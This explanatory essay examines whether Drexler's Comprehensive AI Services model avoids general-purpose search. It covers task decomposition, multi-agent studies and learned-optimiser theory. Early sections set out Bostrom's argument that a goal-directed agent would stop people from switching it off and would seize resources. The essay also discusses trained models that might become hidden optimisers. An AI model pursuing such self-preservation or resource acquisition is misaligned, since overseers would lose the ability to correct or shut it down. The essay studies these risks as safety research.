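# Comprehensive AI services and monolithic agents: does splitting a task among narrow systems remove the need for general search?

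## AI services and the argument for splitting tasks

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how very capable artificial intelligence could develop. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that such intelligence could be a growing collection of systems rather than a single artificial mind with its own aims. These systems would translate, design, plan or write software, each delivering a limited result to whoever asked for it. Together they could do any task, because some would build new systems for tasks the collection could not yet do. The alternative is a monolithic agent, one integrated system that chooses its own actions across many domains in pursuit of broad, long-term goals.

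Drexler's case is mainly about goals. His model also gave others hope about how the systems would work internally. If each system has only a narrow task, perhaps none has to become a general-purpose searcher, able to find a plan for almost any end in almost any circumstances. That hope depends on claims about tasks, training and competition that Drexler did not have to make.

### Models, search and agents

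Most AI systems today are trained models, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A model takes in text, images or sensor readings and produces an output. A training program sets the parameters automatically. It runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many such corrections, the outputs become useful. Google's 2016 translation system, which Drexler discusses, learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a version that handled twelve language pairs had 278 million parameters.

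When there is no correct answer to copy, developers often use reinforcement learning. The training program lets the model act, for instance in a game, scores the result, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In both kinds of training, people choose the data and the measure of success but not the procedure that the parameters end up encoding, and they usually cannot identify that procedure afterwards by inspecting the parameters.

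That procedure may or may not involve search. Search means generating or comparing possible plans or answers at run time and picking one by how well it meets a goal. An online map searches when it scores several routes for distance and traffic and displays the best. A heuristic is a fixed rule or learned response that gives an answer without comparing alternatives, like a taxi driver's habit of always taking the ring road after four o'clock. (Computer scientists also use the word for the rough estimates that steer a search, but this debate concerns the narrower sense.) The driver's habit is quick and takes little effort, but it fails on the day the ring road floods, while the map finds another route once it has data on the closure.

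Even so, the map only compares routes. General search, short for general-purpose search, works for a wide range of goals and situations, including new ones. For example, a person can use it to plan both a journey and a legal defence.

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with his later report, Drexler (2018) said he would use the word for a system that is best thought of as goal-directed, does some planning, and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent by this definition, though its goal lasts only until it reaches its destination. People feared an agent whose goals had no such end point.

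The fear concerns what an agent with long-term goals would find useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Whatever an agent's final goal, the agent is more likely to reach it if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, has better technology and controls more resources. Researchers call these aims convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would converge on them as means. Even a modest final goal can lead to them. Drexler recalls a remark of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, from around 1990, that converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery would serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. An agent far more capable than people would then have reason to stop anyone from switching it off, and people might be unable to prevent this.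 The agent would not need to be malicious, but its goal would have to be distant or open-ended enough for survival and extra resources to help.

### From tool AI to the 2019 report

Some people doubted that advanced AI would be an agent. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell, which Karnofsky then co-directed, did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In his summary, the Institute believed that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably have a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and would reshape the world to maximise it, so the outcome would depend on choosing the right function. Karnofsky thought this reasoning neglected a simpler possibility, which he called tool AI.

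He described the tool and the agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool reports it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. The essay *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that has to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool would show both plans to a person, whereas an agent would carry out whichever scored higher.

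Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool, and he believed that practically all existing software could run in the same way. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any, in which case programmers could leave out the execution. So his tool searches, and a tool version of AGI would search very generally. It was supposed to be safe because it had no overarching aim and a person would decide whether to act on its answers.

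Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, replied the same year that the English phrase hid most of the difficulty. A planner that could deal with any subject would need a model of the world, a way to find good plans without trying them all, and a way to explain a plan to people who might be unable to check it. If the planner selects its explanations by predicting how the reader will respond, it is already choosing actions that affect someone. He also doubted that software would by default advise rather than act. Engine controllers and trading programs act without human approval because getting it each time would be impractical.

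Bostrom's book came out two years later and focused attention on powerful agents. Drexler, who worked across the hall from him, wrote his response as a series of documents that circulated among AI safety researchers from December 2016 to November 2018, then published them together as the 2019 report. In *Book Review*, an account of the report for general readers, Scott Alexander (2019) described Drexler's thesis as more or less a combination of two older ideas, tool AI and the economist Robin Hanson's expectation of an ecosystem of many AIs instead of a single dominant one. Karnofsky's earlier proposal had kept the tool from acting, while Drexler lets some of his systems act but limits their tasks.

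### Services, and the service of making them

For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. An AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In the CAIS model, a growing set of these services, including the service of making new services, can together do any task. Large services would use smaller ones, as commercial software does now, and Drexler expects the architecture to be "neither atomized nor monolithic". He does not exclude agents, and in the talk he called them "great" and said that the question was what kind and for what scope.

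Drexler's main example is language translation. A translation system takes in one string of characters and puts out another. Doing this superbly would require a great deal of knowledge, such as chemistry for a chemistry textbook, history for a memoir, and psychology for a novel. A system that had more of this knowledge than any human translator would still finish the passage and stop. Later events don't affect whether the translation was right, so acquiring more computers or guarding against shutdown would only divert effort from the job. Drexler concludes that a system can have superhuman skill and very broad knowledge of the world without behaving strategically.

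Drexler says that dividing a broad task among components with restricted competence could help with safety, but that some tasks, such as translation, require wide and integrated knowledge. A translation system is narrow because it is trained for a single task. Popular accounts of the model are less careful about this distinction and can give the impression that every service must be an ignorant specialist. Alexander, for example, compares services to machines that each take over one ability of the human body, as the car does for running, the crane for lifting and the gun for fighting. In his account, a service that ran presidential campaigns could not design a rocket, just as Photoshop could not run a spreadsheet.

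A fixed list of services, however long, would fall short of general intelligence because people would eventually want something that was not on it. Drexler answers that if AI can automate human tasks one after another, it can automate AI research the same way, since that research also consists of human tasks. He told an audience in 2018 that this had already begun, with programs that outdid specialists at designing neural networks and choosing the settings for training them. A full development service would interpret a client's request, ask about whatever was unclear, suggest a design, build and test it, then monitor and upgrade the finished system. Different systems could handle different steps. Someone who asked for a new ability would receive a new system, and no existing system would have to rewrite itself. AI development could still become extremely fast as tools improved the tools that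 made them, but the improvement would take place across a whole technology rather than inside one agent seeking to become more capable.

This requires separating learning from competence. People call children intelligent for learning quickly and experts intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. Drexler imagines a scientist who cannot form long-term memories because of a drug or an injury, but who could still produce brilliant solutions. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence by training a model and releasing it as a fixed version. Reinforcement learning rewards shape the model's behaviour during training but play no part in its later performance. Developers can collect experience from many copies and use it for the next release. A translator can therefore be deployed without the ability to learn other skills, and it can be trained by a system that does not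 itself translate.

Drexler said in the talk that the C in CAIS takes the place of the G in AGI, a term he avoids because people who say "AGI" usually mean an agent. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a pool of development services could have that ability even if no member had it alone. "Comprehensive" describes the range of the whole collection rather than a property of one machine, as "general" had. He meant the model both as a description of how AI development already worked and as advice to keep it that way.

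### The argument in four premises

The argument for doing without general search builds on the idea of bounded services and adds claims about how those services work internally. Drexler does not make the argument in this form, so the four premises below are a reconstruction of what it needs.

1. Valuable tasks split into bounded parts.
2. A system can do each part without general search.
3. Putting the parts together needs no general search either.
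4. The result competes well enough that people use it instead of a unified agent.

The premise about splitting, or task decomposition, is that a project divides into jobs with definite products. For a new city bridge, these would include a survey of the riverbed, a traffic forecast, structural calculations, a budget, and a set of drawings. The premise has to hold for most of the work that people would otherwise give to a monolithic agent, so a few convenient examples would not establish it.

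The claim that each part can do without general search allows the parts to do limited search. The structural program can compare ten thousand combinations of beams and still be unable to plan anything except a structure. The claim excludes components that have to work out how to pursue unfamiliar goals in unfamiliar conditions. A related hypothesis is that training on a narrow task is less likely to produce a learned optimiser, meaning a trained model that itself carries out search.

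Suppose next that the survey finds a geological fault under the river. A coordinator then has to decide whether to move the bridge, redesign the foundations or order another survey, and has to fit the new results to the old ones. The coordinator is whatever decides which system does what next and combines the results, and it can be a person, fixed code or a model. If the coordinator has to be a general searcher, splitting the task has only moved general search elsewhere in the system. The premise about putting the parts together rules out a coordinator of this kind.

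Those three premises would show at most that people could get the work done without general search. The claim about competition concerns which systems they will use. A city can buy its bridge from a well-organised set of services or from one system that handles the whole project, and it will compare them on price, speed and quality. Drexler argued in 2019 that monolithic agents would be harder to build and no more valuable, though he revisited the services model in 2023, after large language models arrived.

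### No general search and no long-term goals

Readers can conclude from the services model that the services need no general search, or that they need no long-term goals. These are different conclusions, but they are easy to confuse because the monolithic agent of the older picture searched for plans in every domain to achieve a long-term goal.

General search and long-term goals can each exist without the other. A general version of Karnofsky's tool would search for plans on any subject but have no goal beyond answering the question. A standing order that pays into a pension every month for forty years serves a long-term goal without comparing any options.

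Drexler's report defends "no long-term goals" by pointing out a condition in Bostrom's own argument, which is that convergent instrumental goals follow from final goals that concern the future, particularly those of indefinite scope and duration. Drexler argues that practical tasks, including developing, monitoring and upgrading other services, are bounded or can easily be made so. He also draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If this is right, a highly intelligent system can have the goal of translating one page. Pursuing survival or resources brings no benefit for such a goal and uses up computation, so optimising the system for its task gives developers a way to suppress that pursuit.

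Drexler also argues that many services do not automatically form a single agent. Some would compete with each other, and others would criticise the rest's proposals. A fixed program that keeps no memory between jobs has little chance to negotiate a common plan. Drexler accepts that people could deliberately assemble services into a dangerous agent, and he treats the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour as a real concern. But he claims that high intelligence does not in itself make this the default.

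None of these steps depends on how a service arrives at its answer. Drexler expects advanced services to "perform creative search" when they design things, and he describes without alarm trained systems in which curiosity and an internal model of the world guide a search for unexpected solutions. He comes closest to ruling out general search when he argues that, if developers try to limit computing power, optimising for a task removes abilities the task does not use. Just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. This is a reason to expect little planning unrelated to the task, but a service whose task is to design whatever its client asks for may still need a great deal of planning to do it.

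## Which tasks can be split into bounded parts

The first premise requires parts that different systems can work on separately, not just a division on paper. A split is clean when the parts depend little on one another, pass their results through a limited interface, and can be checked separately.

In the bridge project, the survey of the riverbed comes close to this. The surveyors need to know little more than where the bridge might stand. They hand over a few pages of depths and soil strengths, which a second team can check by drilling its own holes. The shape of the bridge is harder to divide. An architect and a structural engineer who work on the same arch change each other's plans with every draft. Each would have to explain almost everything they had considered, and neither's work could be judged on its own. A manager could still give the two jobs to separate offices, but the offices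 would spend much of their time consulting each other or produce a worse bridge.

### How closely fields of knowledge connect

Drexler thinks large tasks can usually be divided cleanly, and he takes much of his evidence from how people work. Companies employ organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and customer service staff. These specialists can train in parallel because each body of knowledge depends little on the others, and Drexler also sees little benefit in merging their daily work. Someone has to coordinate them to run a chemical plant, but that job overlaps only slightly with chemistry or accounting.

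Drexler divides engineering design similarly. One component talks with the client and turns sketches and gestures into a rough concept. Another turns the concept into technical specifications. The core of the system generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, and a shared library keeps earlier designs for reuse. Human engineers organise their work roughly this way, and Drexler argues that a single opaque agent would have to do the same jobs internally. He expects real systems to divide further, since the methods for designing a computer chip differ from those for designing an aircraft's structure.

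Splitting a task may also improve the systems that do each part. A system that learns to drive only from road data will rarely see a child chasing a ball, though this happens often on playgrounds. Drexler would give the driving system access to a separate model of human behaviour, trained in a range of settings and useful for many other tasks.

In correspondence with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised the report, Drexler put the claim more generally. He expected few direct links between competencies such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning. He thought this followed from the structure of the tasks, not from the limits of human minds. Shah suspected that those limits were the reason, and that people break large tasks into orderly pieces because they have too little brain capacity and too little data to gain from handling everything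 at once. He admitted he did not know how to argue the point further.

The division of labour among people cannot settle this disagreement, because we would expect it under either view. Chemistry takes years to learn, so people would specialise whether or not it had useful links to Greek. Drexler himself says that people learn so slowly that they must be trained in parallel.

Evidence from machines avoids this problem, at least in part. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from thousands. The networks specialised during training without being assigned roles. But the designers had built the system from separate networks, partly to save computation, so the example does not show that an undivided system with more computing power would have done worse. The specialities were also peculiar combinations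 of grammar and meaning, unlike the roles a person would assign. One reader of the exchange between Drexler and Shah suggested a more direct test: train two networks on unrelated tasks, connect their internal layers, and see how much training makes use of the connections.

Even if Drexler is right about fields, a single job can still be hard to split, and some of the hardest work to split lies within one subject. Work that combines chemistry and Greek, by contrast, is easy to split when a chemist can send an archaeologist a short list of the compounds found in a jar.

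### An essay, and the size of lumps

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo used writing that piece as his example of a task that seemed hard to split. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind for most of the time he was writing. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed frequently as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the work of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that did the writing.

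Writing the essay doesn't meet the conditions for a clean split. A summary of Ngo's impression would be short enough to pass to the writer, but the writer would soon need something it left out. Information also has to go back the other way, because writing a paragraph can show that the writer has misunderstood the idea. Checking the paragraph separately would catch bad grammar but miss a misreading of Drexler.

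Ngo objected to requiring that people specify or even understand the roles of an advanced AI's internal modules, not to the modules themselves. He expected systems that learned their own internal organisation to perform better. Drexler also allows for much learned organisation. He says that components can be distinct and still deeply integrated, and he told Shah that they could exchange numerical codes that people cannot read. Such codes might carry much more of Ngo's impression than a written summary could. Shah replied that closer integration would make the whole system more opaque, so people would find it harder to know what information each part had. Letting components exchange more information makes more tasks divisible, but sacrifices the separate checks that made dividing them attractive.

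Drexler could also treat writing the whole essay as one bounded task. This would preserve his claim about long-term goals, but it would give less support to the idea that services need no general search. A system that has to find, test and rearrange its own argument must plan far more than one that corrects spelling.

So it matters how much valuable work comes in pieces this large. Robin Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, treated this as the main disagreement between Drexler and his critics. Hanson defines a lump as a wide set of tasks that one service could do much more efficiently than several. He compared lumps to large firms. Marx and Engels expected industries to merge until a few giants ran the economy, but most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow that large. Economists have studied why under the name "make versus buy". A company tends to make something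 itself when it has to fit closely with the company's main decisions, or when a contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Where neither reason applies, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

The comparison with firms favours a mixture of large and small services over a single system that does everything. Hanson thought that Drexler's critics were too quick to dismiss what past software and business had taught about this. But people run firms, and they draw the boundaries partly according to how hard it is to explain things to one another, so the comparison is also open to Shah's objection. The size of a firm is also a poor measure of how far its work can be divided. A car maker with a hundred thousand employees splits its work into thousands of jobs, and its reasons for keeping them within one company may have little to do with whether they could be done separately.

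### Factored cognition

Some researchers tried to find out whether tasks like Ngo's can be divided after all. Factored cognition is the idea of answering a hard question through a tree of small questions, each handled by someone who does not see the whole context. Suppose the question is whether a 300-page report was right to blame rust for the collapse of a bridge. The person at the top might ask which parts had rusted, how much load they carried, and whether the report considered other causes. Each question goes to someone else, who can split it again, until the questions are small enough to answer from a page or a single measurement. The answers then go back up the tree. The researchers hoped that a large enough tree could do work that would otherwise take one person months of thought.

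Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea on people around 2019. In one set of experiments, programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles, starting from the code and notes that earlier participants had left. Some of the relays reached a solution. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an Ought experiment that gave participants much less context. The researchers built short, structured arguments for both true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid.

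This method exposed some of the false claims because their arguments contained a step that looked implausible even on its own. But the participants disagreed a lot about individual steps, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. It expected larger trees and better instructions to help, and later turned to building research tools with language models. These small experiments with people show how much a reader can depend on context to judge even one sentence about a film, but they do not show that factored cognition fails in general.

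### How errors multiply

Unreliable judgements of single steps matter because the errors compound. Suppose a system performs each step correctly 99.9% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody checks the work. The chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the reliability per step falls to 99%, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

The same arithmetic applies to a single agent that takes all the steps itself, so it is not an argument against splitting. Splitting creates points where someone can check the work. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and has those steps redone correctly, the error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake rises from 37% to about 90%. This only works if the checker can recognise an error from the step itself, which Ought's participants had trouble doing.

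*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of checking to a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Language models that had to write out the entire solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but failed almost completely with more.

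Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Each copy received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and only these were passed on to the next copy. For every move, the program collected independent answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

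The mathematics of the voting explains how a fallible model could do this. Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is right, and suppose that only one wrong answer competes with it. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

If each answer is correct 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing the million-move puzzle without error. A lead of three raises this to about 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

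The method becomes impractical with larger pieces. A copy that had to produce 10,000 moves at a time would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so the program would take an extremely long time to collect matching correct answers. Meyerson and colleagues derive a formula showing that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each piece.

Voting also depends on the copies making different mistakes, because the wrong answer wins if most of them make the same one. When the researchers ran a sample of 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and the researchers warn that a single unusually error-prone step can ruin a long task.

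Meyerson and colleagues, not the model, supplied the split and the strategy. They decided in advance that one move would be one step, and they wrote the strategy into every prompt to test whether models could carry out a plan they did not have to invent. (Models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody gives them one.) They also acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. Their result is strong evidence that a task's length alone does not prevent a clean split, provided that the state of the work fits into a few lines and someone already knows the method. They leave open whether there are important problems that have no such split, or whose split would take too much computation to find. Making the split when no person has supplied it is a separate difficulty, though models that did their own splitting showed promise at multiplying large numbers in early trials.

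### Where teams of agents gain and lose

Most work has no known procedure, and the results of splitting it vary widely. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of test tasks. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as a web search, reading the result and choosing again. The study tested four kinds of team. In one, agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the other three, agents answered to a central orchestrator, debated with each other, or did both. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, team and test. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

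| Type of task | Worst team, compared with a single agent | Best team, compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information across websites | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Working at a computer's command line | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft crafting game | −70% | −39% |

These are relative changes in the average score. In financial analysis, a team under an orchestrator raised it from 0.35 to 0.63. In the crafting game, independent agents lowered it from 0.57 to 0.17.

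The records of individual runs suggest why. A single agent with a financial question searched for news, then looked at company filings, and ran out of turns before it had gathered enough information. A team could search different sources at the same time, and its members needed little from one another until the end. In the crafting game, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns: look up the recipe, place the stone, craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was useful, because looking up the recipe was quick and every agent could already see the inventory, but the team spent its budget on messages about the other two.

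A task can be split even when its steps depend on one another, as in the Towers of Hanoi, where every move depends on the one before. But in that puzzle each copy received everything it needed in a few lines, and the researchers improved reliability by collecting at least three answers per move. Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed, so each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone. That limit and a poor choice of roles caused some of the loss in the crafting game, and a different split might have done better.

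Teams also helped less where a single agent was already good, and they tended to lower the score once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The fitted model behind this finding explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back to test it. Two of the six tests used just 20 tasks for each combination, and stronger language models have since appeared. Every team also consisted of general-purpose language models, so the gains in finance show that the work can be divided, but not that narrow systems could do the parts.

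In the same study, independent agents multiplied errors by an estimated factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when an orchestrator checked results before combining them. These estimates, based on records of the runs, measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures. The corresponding factor for failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Relative to a single agent, communication overhead ranged from 58% for independent agents to 515% for teams that combined an orchestrator with direct discussion. A later study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), measured how this overhead changes with team size. Teams of agents built applications, and each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. Beyond that range, each added agent saved less, and coordination came to dominate the processing. The study measured efficiency, so the team that used the least text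 per agent did not necessarily build the best application.

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used records of runs to identify 14 kinds of failure in such teams. They sorted these into three groups: poor design of the system and its roles, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. People who labelled the records agreed closely on the kinds of failure, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Better design could prevent many of these failures, so a team's failure at a task is weak evidence that the task can't be split. The diorite wall didn't need a team, and the Towers of Hanoi needed a different kind of team from the ones that Kim and colleagues tried. Nobody has yet shown a good way to split an essay like Ngo's.

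## When training produces search instead of fixed rules

Even when a task is split cleanly among narrow systems, training rather than the developer determines how each system does its part. The result may be a set of heuristics, a search, or a mixture of the two. Whether the systems can do without general search therefore depends on which tasks lead training to produce search.

Most later writers start from the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches using an objective represented inside it. Useful behaviour does not show that a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching beforehand.

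A network can learn to play tic-tac-toe without searching, like the bottle cap, because a few simple rules are enough to play the game perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for that. The best chess programs of the time combined learned judgement with a hand-written search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play well without such a procedure would plausibly have to learn something like one itself.

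### Tuning responses or learning to search

Their model of this choice measures effort in bits. A policy is a rule for what to do, and each bit of effort halves the set of remaining policies, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidates to one. The training program can do the narrowing in advance by tuning the model's responses, or it can produce a model that does some of the narrowing itself at run time.

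Suppose a task contains *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let *P* be the total training effort, *x* the bits of search that the model does in each situation, and *f*(*x*) the training effort it takes to produce a model that can search that much. The rest of the effort, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into tuning, and the training program has to spread it over all *N* situations. Search does not have to be spread out like this, because the model does it afresh in whatever situation it meets. Each situation therefore receives

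(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the value of *x* that makes this total largest. One more bit of search adds one bit in every situation. If it takes *c* bits of training effort, each situation loses *c*/*N* bits of tuning. Extra search therefore increases the total whenever *c* is smaller than *N*. As the number of situations grows, the loss in each one shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at one bit.

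They compare this with evolution. A plant's responses are simple because they come almost entirely from evolution, which had to tune them for every environment the species might meet. An animal with a nervous system can work out part of its response on the spot, using information that wasn't available during its evolution.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if varied situations favour search, a narrow task should favour heuristics. Under the heading of task restriction, they suggest keeping the tasks on which developers train AI systems highly restricted, and they cite Drexler's report for a way to do it. They raise the possibility that many separate services could together match a generally intelligent system and remain competitive, while each would be less likely to become a learned optimiser. They do not work out the drawbacks of this approach.

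### A worked example

Suppose the training effort *P* is 10,000 bits, each bit of search takes 100 bits of training, so that *f*(*x*) = 100*x*, and the model has time for at most 50 bits of search. Search then helps only if *N* exceeds 100.

A single system has to handle 1,000 situations. Tuning alone would give each situation 10 bits. Learning to search as much as possible uses 5,000 bits of training effort and leaves 5,000 for tuning, or 5 bits per situation. The search adds 50 bits to each situation, for a total of 55 bits.

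If the same work is split among twenty services, each has 50 situations and 500 bits of training effort. Tuning again gives each situation 10 bits. A service that used all 500 bits for search would get only 5 bits of search and have no training effort left for tuning.

| Arrangement | Total training effort | Search per situation | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, tuning only | 10,000 | 0 | 10 |
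| One system, full search | 10,000 | 50 | 55 |
| Twenty services, tuning only | 10,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Twenty services, all effort on search | 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Twenty services, tuned to match full search | 55,000 | 0 | 55 |

Restricting the tasks does prevent search here, since training would produce twenty services that do not search, but they are much worse at their jobs than the single system. To reach 55 bits by tuning alone, they would together need 55,000 bits of training effort, 5.5 times the budget. The single system spends the effort of learning to search once and uses the ability in 1,000 situations, whereas each service would have to spend that effort separately and could use the ability in only 50.

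The result depends mainly on assuming that the situations have nothing in common. Suppose instead that the 1,000 situations fall into 20 types and that one policy suits every situation of a type. The single system has only 20 policies to tune, so tuning alone gives each 500 bits. Full search would reduce that to 300. In most real tasks, the situations share a lot of structure. A translator never sees most sentences twice, but the same grammar applies to nearly all of them, so the number of different inputs is a poor guide to how much a model would gain from search.

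Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is vague for this reason. It is unclear whether *N* is larger for an environment that keeps the same broad features while its details vary at random, or for one that contains two very different kinds of situation with little variety within each. They also assume that search is equally hard to learn however varied the task is, on the grounds that a search procedure looks much the same wherever it is used.

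The constant 100-bit requirement is another simplification. Training improves a model in small steps, and half a search procedure may be useless, so training might never reach a complete one even where it would perform best. The formula also leaves out the computation search requires each time the model runs. It gives a reason to expect more search in more varied tasks, but we cannot use it to predict whether a particular service will search.

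The same work makes another argument, which depends less on variety. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and a search procedure can be more compact than a long list of responses. Even a network trained on one long maze might learn to solve mazes in general, if a general method took less to encode than every turn of the route.

### What general search would involve

The services argument allows components that do limited search, such as chess programs, but not components that can plan for many different goals. Hubinger's model does not distinguish between these two kinds of component.

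John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, tried to describe the more general ability using the example of a man who helped run an online forum. Over a couple of years, he found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, and set the forum's moderation rules. He did most of these jobs only once, so he could not have had a practised routine for each. Wentworth considers a search general if it has this flexibility, whatever method it uses to find a plan.

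He thought many people rejected the idea because they pictured search as listing complete plans and crossing out the bad ones, which is far too slow for most problems. People plan a trip to the supermarket differently. Shops are plentiful and free time is scarce, so they first look for a gap in the diary and then pick a shop near where they will be. Frozen food has to get home quickly, so they will probably go at the end of the day. This rules out most possible trips without considering each one.

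Wentworth calls the first step in that example relaxation. The planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls turns the shortest path into a straight line, and the length of that line suggests which corridors to try first. Relaxation works on many kinds of problem, so a planner that can do it can produce a guide when a problem arrives instead of having to learn a new one for each kind.

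The second ingredient is recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller versions of the same problem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first find routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco and to Sacramento. It can use the same method for these if the method accepts any starting point and destination. Wentworth argues that recursion leads training to favor planners that can take on new goals, because a planner with one fixed goal would not help with the subproblems.

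Such a planner can also reuse much of what it learns, including its guides and stored solutions, when it pursues different goals in the same environment. For example, someone with very little free time does well to check the diary first, whether planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. This rule depends far more on the person's circumstances than on the goal.

The point about recursion is a problem for the services argument because it applies within a single task. A service that designs bridges has one kind of final product, but it may have to work out how to float a crane into position or keep a pier dry while the concrete sets. If the most efficient way to handle such subproblems is a planner that accepts any of them, the planner will be broader than the service's final goal. Still, Wentworth's argument only calls for a planner general enough to handle the subproblems the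 service faces. A service that checks spelling has very few, and even the bridge-design service would get no practice at unrelated tasks such as moderating a forum.

### The price of searching at run time

In the same month, Ivan Vendrov had argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that there is little reason to expect training to produce search. Gradient descent is the usual training method, and it corrects a model's parameters in small steps. Vendrov accepted that the shortest program for a problem often searches. An extreme example is a program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until the items are in order. It takes very few lines to write but could take longer than the age of the universe to sort a pack of cards.

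A neural network has a fixed amount of computation to work with. Vendrov imagined one with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct response. He thought training would probably produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", except in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random, where a model might have no better option than to search.

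Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this view. They expected a penalty on running time to discourage search. They also thought that models would usually rely mostly on heuristics when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it.

Wentworth's account partly changed Vendrov's mind. Vendrov accepted that the ability to generate guides by relaxation was a strong reason to expect search inside trained models, even though search takes a lot of computation. He thought recursion was a good reason to expect search only in recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves and so can repeat a procedure. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do not do this while producing a single word. He still rejected the argument from compactness.

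Some of the disagreement came from the word "search". Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best. By that measure, a person who solves a problem by analogy and directly considers a few dozen possibilities is hardly searching, but Wentworth would call that person a general searcher. Wentworth's sense is more useful for judging the services argument, because a component that can plan for unfamiliar goals is a problem for the argument however few plans it compares. Vendrov's objection is strong against slow, exhaustive comparison but weaker against the efficient planning in the supermarket example.

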